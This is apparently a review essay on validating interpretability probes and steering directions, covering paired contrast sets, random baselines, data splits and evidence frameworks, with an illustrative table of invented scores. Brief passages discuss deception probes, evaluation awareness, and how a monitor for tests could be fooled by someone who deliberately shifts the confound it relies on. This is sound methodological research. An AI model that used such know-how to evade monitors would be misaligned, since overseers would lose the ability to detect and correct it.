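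*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows what a rule set in advance can prevent. Yen gave a model biographies with one altered year and asked it to list the claims in them, correcting any errors. Yen tested whether a probe trained on other conflicts between a text and a model's memory could separate 108 claims with the true year from 62 with the altered one. At the last of 21 layers tested, the probe's AUROC was 0.98.

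Random directions did surprisingly well on the same claims. At that layer, 95% of them had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. If scores were unrelated to the labels, the range for groups of this size would be only about 0.41 to 0.59. Using that narrower range as the baseline would have greatly understated how well random directions can do, so researchers have to measure this on their own contrast set.

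Yen had decided beforehand that the probe must beat such controls at at least half of the layers, and it didn't. After correction for the number of layers, only the result at the last layer remained significant, and only for some ways of drawing the random directions. If Yen had reported only the best layer, the probe would have looked almost perfect.

The plan also needs a rule for negative results. A difference that isn't statistically significant may be large but poorly measured. To claim that hedge words don't matter, the team would have to name the largest effect it considers negligible, say 0.05, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

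### Test on new wordings and sources

Both members of a pair must be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Yen's data contained two versions of each question, with opposite labels. When a random split separated them, test accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because nearly every test text closely resembled a training text with the opposite label. Keeping the versions together gave 56%. When near-copies have the same label, separating them makes the score too high instead.

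Keeping pairs together isn't enough if the same templates appear in both the training and test sets. A probe trained on "I checked the train times" and tested on "I checked the bus times" can succeed by detecting the word "checked". Holding out the whole template tests the probe on a new way of knowing, such as "The timetable is in my hand". *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further by sorting its scenarios into eight types of setting, such as companies and laboratories, and testing probes on each type after training them on the other seven.

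Texts from a new source are an even harder test. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes for the intent behind a prompt by holding out one of 29 datasets at a time. It concludes that the probes learn a mixture of intent and the surface features of particular datasets. A contrast set written by one author or language model also has such features, so the test pairs should ideally come from a different author or model.

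Good results on pairs may also fail to predict how a probe performs on ordinary text, where the property is often absent. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) gives the example of a gender probe that perfectly separates "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor". If only 30% of the texts in each class mention gender and the rest carry no information about it, the paper's formula limits even a perfect probe to an AUROC of 0.755. A lower score on realistic text therefore doesn't by itself show that the probe has failed.

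### The hedging example in numbers

Suppose the team has written 40 scenarios like the one about trains, none of them used to find the direction. A probe based on the direction gives each text a score between 0 and 1. These are the invented averages:

| Speaker | With a hedge | Without a hedge | Effect of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Certain | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
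| Effect of uncertainty | 0.11 | 0.25 | |

The naive contrast compares unsure speakers who hedge with certain speakers who don't, and gives 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77. The hedge accounts for about three quarters of this difference, so the contrast is weaker evidence for a direction of uncertainty than it looks. In the factorial analysis, the average effect of the hedge is (0.52 + 0.66)/2 = 0.59 and that of uncertainty is (0.11 + 0.25)/2 = 0.18, which add up to 0.77.

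The interaction is 0.11 − 0.25 = −0.14, so uncertainty adds less to the score when the text already contains "maybe". Part of this difference may come from the scale, because a score of 0.81 has little room to rise. Converting the averages to log-odds, which have no upper limit, gives effects of 0.99 with a hedge and 1.33 without. The effect with a hedge is then 75% of the effect without one, compared with 44% on the original scale.

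The interaction is also harder to measure than the average effects. If the effect of uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.30 across scenarios, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.09 to 0.27. With independent noise of equal size in the four versions, the interaction has twice the standard deviation, and its interval is about −0.33 to 0.05. The team could report that uncertainty has an effect but not that the effect depends on the hedge. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many scenarios.

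From these results, the team could claim that, in the kinds of scenario tested, the direction responds mainly to hedge words and more weakly to whether the speaker knows. It couldn't call this a direction for uncertainty, since speakers who hedge despite being certain score 0.81 on average, compared with 0.40 for unsure speakers who don't hedge. The remaining 0.18 might still come from something else that all the unsure versions share, such as a mention of missing information. The scores also don't show whether the model uses the direction, or whether a different direction would track uncertainty better. The team could look for a better one by fitting a direction to the average effect of uncertainty in some scenarios and testing it on new ones.

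### Common faults

| Fault | How it shows itself | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changes a second property | Raters notice the change, or a classifier using only words separates the two sides | Rewrite the edit, or vary the second property independently |
| The writer leaves a trace on one side | A phrase or field appears in only one member of each pair, and removing it changes the result | Edit both members in the same way and add a second writer |
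| The tokens don't line up | Patching has odd effects at positions after the edit | Use replacements of equal length, or read an identical final token |
| A split separates the members of pairs | Test accuracy is far below chance, or falls when pairs stay together | Split by pair |
| The same templates appear in training and test data | The score drops on new wordings | Hold out whole templates, then whole sources |
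| Many pairs come from few templates | The error bars widen sharply after resampling by template | Write more templates |
| The team picks the best layer afterwards | Random directions score nearly as well, or neighbouring layers disagree | Choose the layer in advance or correct for the number tried |

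## Should paired controls be required

A good contrast set takes time and money to build, so requiring one for every claim would change which findings researchers can publish. Some researchers want firm rules because we learn little about a model from a claim that no result could refute. Others would let the evidence required depend on the claim, and some would judge a probe or direction mainly by how well it works.

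### The case for a firm rule

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could help evaluate models, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could show it wrong. They count an explanation as reproducible only if it also holds on inputs unlike those that suggested it.

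Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron makes the model choose the masculine article. The model may be biased if the neuron detects doctors, but if the neuron detects men, the model is only expressing the person's gender. Neither the data nor the neuron's effect on the article shows which one it detects, but testing it on sentences about female doctors, or about men with other jobs, would.

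*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, argues for numerical pass marks fixed before the analysis. Without them, researchers can quietly replace a claim that fell short with a weaker one. But a pass mark can't make up for a poor test. For example, a probe for exam layout could clear any accuracy threshold on a test made up of benchmark questions and chat messages.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state, for every claim, the estimand, the kinds of intervention that support the claim, and its "equivalence class", meaning all the hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. For a probe trained on benchmark questions and chat messages, that class includes both "this is a test" and "this looks like an exam". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) shows that if at least one explanation fits a set of tests perfectly, adding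 tests can shrink the set of explanations that do, but never enlarge it. This is a formal argument for contrast sets, because each new combination of properties is another test that a rival explanation could fail.

Joshi and colleagues require researchers to name the equivalence class, but not to run experiments that would narrow it. A team could publish the original probe, state that it detects either tests or exam layout, and meet this requirement.

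### Matching evidence to the claim

Gupta and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for research on human-like failures in AI, such as deception and self-preservation.

| Level | What the evidence shows | What it requires | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A behaviour occurs at some rate in a stated setting, under a stated scoring method | Observations, from informal reports to controlled benchmarks | Monitoring, further research, or disclosure in a model's documentation |
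| Functional | The behaviour reliably has a safety-relevant effect in a realistic setting, whatever the model's intent | Consistent results across prompts, users and settings, usually with human participants if the effect is on people | Limits on deployment, or outside regulation |
| Causal-mechanistic | A specific cause, such as a training signal, a prompt condition or an internal mechanism, produces the behaviour | Interventions and tests of alternative explanations | Safety arguments that must hold under new conditions |

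For example, measuring how often a model agrees with users' false beliefs gives behavioural evidence. Showing that users then make worse decisions would be functional evidence, and finding what makes the model agree would be causal-mechanistic evidence. A study doesn't have to establish these levels in order, so it can identify a narrow mechanism without showing any harm.

Gupta and colleagues describe the framework as "not intended as a gatekeeping mechanism". But if a paper describes intent or a mechanism without causal-mechanistic evidence, they treat that claim as unsupported and ask the researchers to weaken it.

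The claim that a probe detects deception and not role-play has no obvious place in the levels, because it isn't about a behaviour, its effects or its cause. The paper's checklist covers this claim better. Under it, researchers who use contrasting texts should match them on topic, length, tone and style, and add examples that share surface cues with the target but lack the target property. The checklist describes these as minimum conditions that researchers should adapt to their own work, so this graded framework comes close to requiring paired controls for contrasting texts.

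They base the highest level on Arditi and colleagues' 2024 study of refusal. That team found a direction, removed it, saw refusals of harmful requests disappear, and checked that the model's general abilities stayed about the same. These are good tests of whether the model uses the direction, but as with other interventions, a direction that represents a confound could also pass them.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, part of an online framework for grading interpretability claims, rates ordinary probing as "Proposed", its verdict for a claim without causal support. Adding an intervention can raise the verdict to "Causally suggestive". "Mechanistically supported" requires an intervention, control tasks and agreement with another method. The framework accepts either random labels or a related concept as the control task. If a probe for the depth of a sentence's parse tree actually tracks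 sentence length, only the related-concept control would reveal it. The framework also treats a probe's failure as informative, which seems too generous given how often ordinary probes missed copied digits in Shalev Merin's experiments.

### Exploration and early warnings

Exploratory researchers need to be free to report things they can't yet test properly. Olah and Jermyn point out in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that young sciences often begin with qualitative discoveries. Biologists discovered cells long before doctors could diagnose patients by counting white blood cells, and chemists saw spectral lines before Bohr explained what they revealed about electrons. Requiring matched controls for initial reports might have suppressed both discoveries.

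Gupta and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value but want researchers to label it as exploratory. Méloux and colleagues exempt it from their framework because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. This seems right, and it means the objection counts against requiring paired controls for publication but not against requiring them for conclusions about what a feature represents. A team can report that a feature is active on worked mathematics without calling it a reasoning feature.

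Gupta and colleagues also consider the precautionary argument that waiting for strong evidence may be a mistake when a risk could be catastrophic. Calls for more evidence, for example, delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. They reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Precaution is therefore compatible with careful wording, since a developer can investigate a worrying probe result without first deciding that the model "represents" deception.

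### Does it matter what a detector tracks?

Someone who only wants a working detector may not care which property it detects. Sharkey and colleagues, who otherwise treat probes as sources of hypotheses, say that a probe that detects only a correlate of the concept may be acceptable if the correlation also holds in the data where people will use the probe.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) goes further in this direction. The company's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and would judge its progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger safety goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the change with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods. If steering brings out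 behaviour that a safety team needs to see, it is useful even if nobody is sure what the steering direction represents.

The objection to this view is that a detector relying on a confound fails when the confound shifts. Suppose a monitor for tests really detects exam layout, which 90% of tests and 10% of ordinary requests have. It catches 90% of tests and falsely flags 10% of ordinary requests. If testers then switch to conversational prompts and only 20% of tests keep the layout, the unchanged monitor catches only 20% of tests. Lee and colleagues cite a real case in which a "refusal" feature identified from chat-formatted text failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

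Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of Google DeepMind's plan, adds that the more researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from that goal. Méloux and colleagues note that a test of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it lacks a baseline and an estimate of uncertainty.

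Developers can rely on retesting a monitor on recent data when labelled cases are plentiful, but confirmed cases of deception may be rare, and someone who knows how the monitor works can change the confound on purpose. Matched inputs can show in advance which changes in the data would make the monitor fail. They are less necessary for a developer who claims only that a probe flags spam well in one product than for one who claims to have a lie detector.

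Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, propose a different practical standard, that changing a feature should change the output as its name predicts. For example, strengthening a feature for references to Paris should produce more references to Paris. They compared several methods on four models, using 210 open-ended prompts. The logit lens, which uses the model's own output weights to translate activations into scores for individual words, was generally the most successful method for simple concepts. They suggest that probes and steering vectors did worse partly because they had learned spurious correlations. Prompting did better than the interventions overall, because the interventions often made the text less coherent.

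This standard can expose some badly named features, but it has the same weakness as AxBench: a vector that only makes the word "Paris" more likely would pass. A successful intervention is therefore better evidence that a vector controls the model's output than that it represents a concept.

### Would the rule favour easy concepts?

A strict rule would also favour concepts that are easy to edit, such as grammatical number, over deception, which no single edit can isolate. Sharkey and colleagues call a similar bias in circuits research "streetlight interpretability", because researchers have mostly chosen tasks that are simple to define and study. A rule could reduce this bias by letting researchers narrow their claims. For example, Gupta and colleagues suggest that a study could count a false statement as deception only if the model has access to the truth and the statement increases its reward.

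Carefully edited pairs may also be unlike the text a model normally processes. Lee and colleagues warn that features found on one kind of text may not apply to another. That warning holds for contrast sets as well as the data they replace. A probe could fail on the pairs because the sentences are strange, or succeed on them and fail in ordinary use.

Researchers can reduce this problem by editing real texts, as Gardner and colleagues did, and by also testing on unedited ones. Pairs that differ only in wording help too, because if a probe's scores stay stable on them, strangeness is unlikely to explain its failure on other pairs. The objection is a good reason not to rely on pairs alone, but without them the original confound would remain.

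### Controls that catch other mistakes

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately run many comparisons without correcting for the number. Méloux and colleagues check for similar false positives in neural networks by repeating the analysis used on a trained network on one with random weights, which has learned nothing.

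Their test repeats the analysis on *B* randomised networks and computes

*p* = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.0099.

They tried this with 100 randomised versions of BERT and probes for whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers showed a statistically significant difference. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A probe can therefore read it even if training added nothing.

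The result was more favourable in a study of places, where probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones, and clearly better by the end. The model had apparently learned something about location beyond what its embeddings contained.

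A minimal pair wouldn't reveal this difference between learned and inherited information. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes the activations of a random network too, and a probe may detect the change. Comparison with a random network, in turn, can't expose a confound that the trained model has learned. If training teaches a model to recognise exam layout, a probe for exam layout will beat the random baseline.

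Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used random baselines in a different place. They left the language model as it was but fixed or restricted parts of the SAE at random values. On three standard measures, these baselines did almost as well as fully trained SAEs:

| Measure | Random baseline | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions of features match their activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
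| How well individual features pick out concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How well features support targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines were only partly random. In one version, training could move each feature's direction as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at least 0.8, so up to 36% of the direction's squared length could be learned. The results still show that good scores on these measures are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

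The team also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. This matters when researchers use pairs to choose a feature, because one of the team's dictionaries had 73,728 features, and some of those will probably separate almost any two sets of texts. Testing the chosen feature on new pairs helps rule out a chance match, and running the same search on a randomised SAE shows whether the SAE's training contributed anything.

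Researchers can test whether a method works at all by trying it on models whose contents they already know. Sharkey and colleagues describe networks whose weights researchers compile from a simple program, so the correct explanation is known in advance. A method that can't find the program's variables in such a network has little chance of working in a larger model. Success is less conclusive, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that focusing on toy models may encourage methods that fail in realistic settings.

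Interventions can also distinguish explanations that no edit to the input can. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, to *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Every change to the input changes both copies, so a circuit containing only *A*, only *B*, or both predicts the output perfectly. But if a researcher sets *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit with only *B* wrongly predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only *A*.

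| Control | What it can catch that pairs miss | What pairs can catch that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised network | The result doesn't depend on anything the model learned | The model learned the confound |
| Random directions | Many other directions would do as well | The chosen direction is special because of a confound |
| Transfer to a new domain | The result depends on one source, author or template | The confound accompanies the concept in both domains |
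| Model with a known property | The method misses a property that is there | In the model of interest, the method finds a confound |
| Intervention on activations | The model doesn't use the information, or has a second copy | The model uses the confound |

None of these controls can replace matched inputs for a claim about which concept a probe or direction tracks. They help with other questions that often arise about such a claim, and some take little compute. Méloux and colleagues note that randomly rotating a layer's activations or shuffling the labels doesn't require retraining the model.

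### What researchers ask for now

The pressure for better controls appears to come mainly from proposals and voluntary checklists. Two papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 included checklists. Gupta and colleagues ask for matched contrasts in theirs, and Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) ask for falsifiable claims in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. Joshi and colleagues have written a checklist for comparing claims with evidence, and Korznikov and colleagues offer their random baselines as a minimum test for new kinds of SAE. ICML accepted the first two papers, but its reviewers don't necessarily apply these standards to other papers.

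Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 617 papers on explaining AI models, from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, by having a language model answer questions about them. About 56% of the papers claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These figures are approximate, since the language model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of the 25 they checked.

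In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 38.2% had used sanity checks in a recent project, 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Most respondents used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, so the survey is only indirect evidence about probes and steering.

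Some benchmark designers have gone further and built the controls into the test. Running a lie detector on von Klinski and colleagues' data shows whether it tracks truth or compliance, and Goyal and Daumé's checks show whether steering against overrefusal also weakens a model's resistance to jailbreaks. Practice at the large laboratories varies by project. Anthropic's emotion study included the Tylenol prompts that differ by one digit, while Google DeepMind's team chose to rely on proxy tasks.

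*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) shows that routine controls can eliminate many promising results. The study tested 141 hypotheses about the internal structure of models trained on biological data. About 40 looked at least partly positive at first, but only roughly 27 of those survived their main control, and fewer than 15 survived a stricter one. The study reports all 141 results, including about 70 that were clearly negative.
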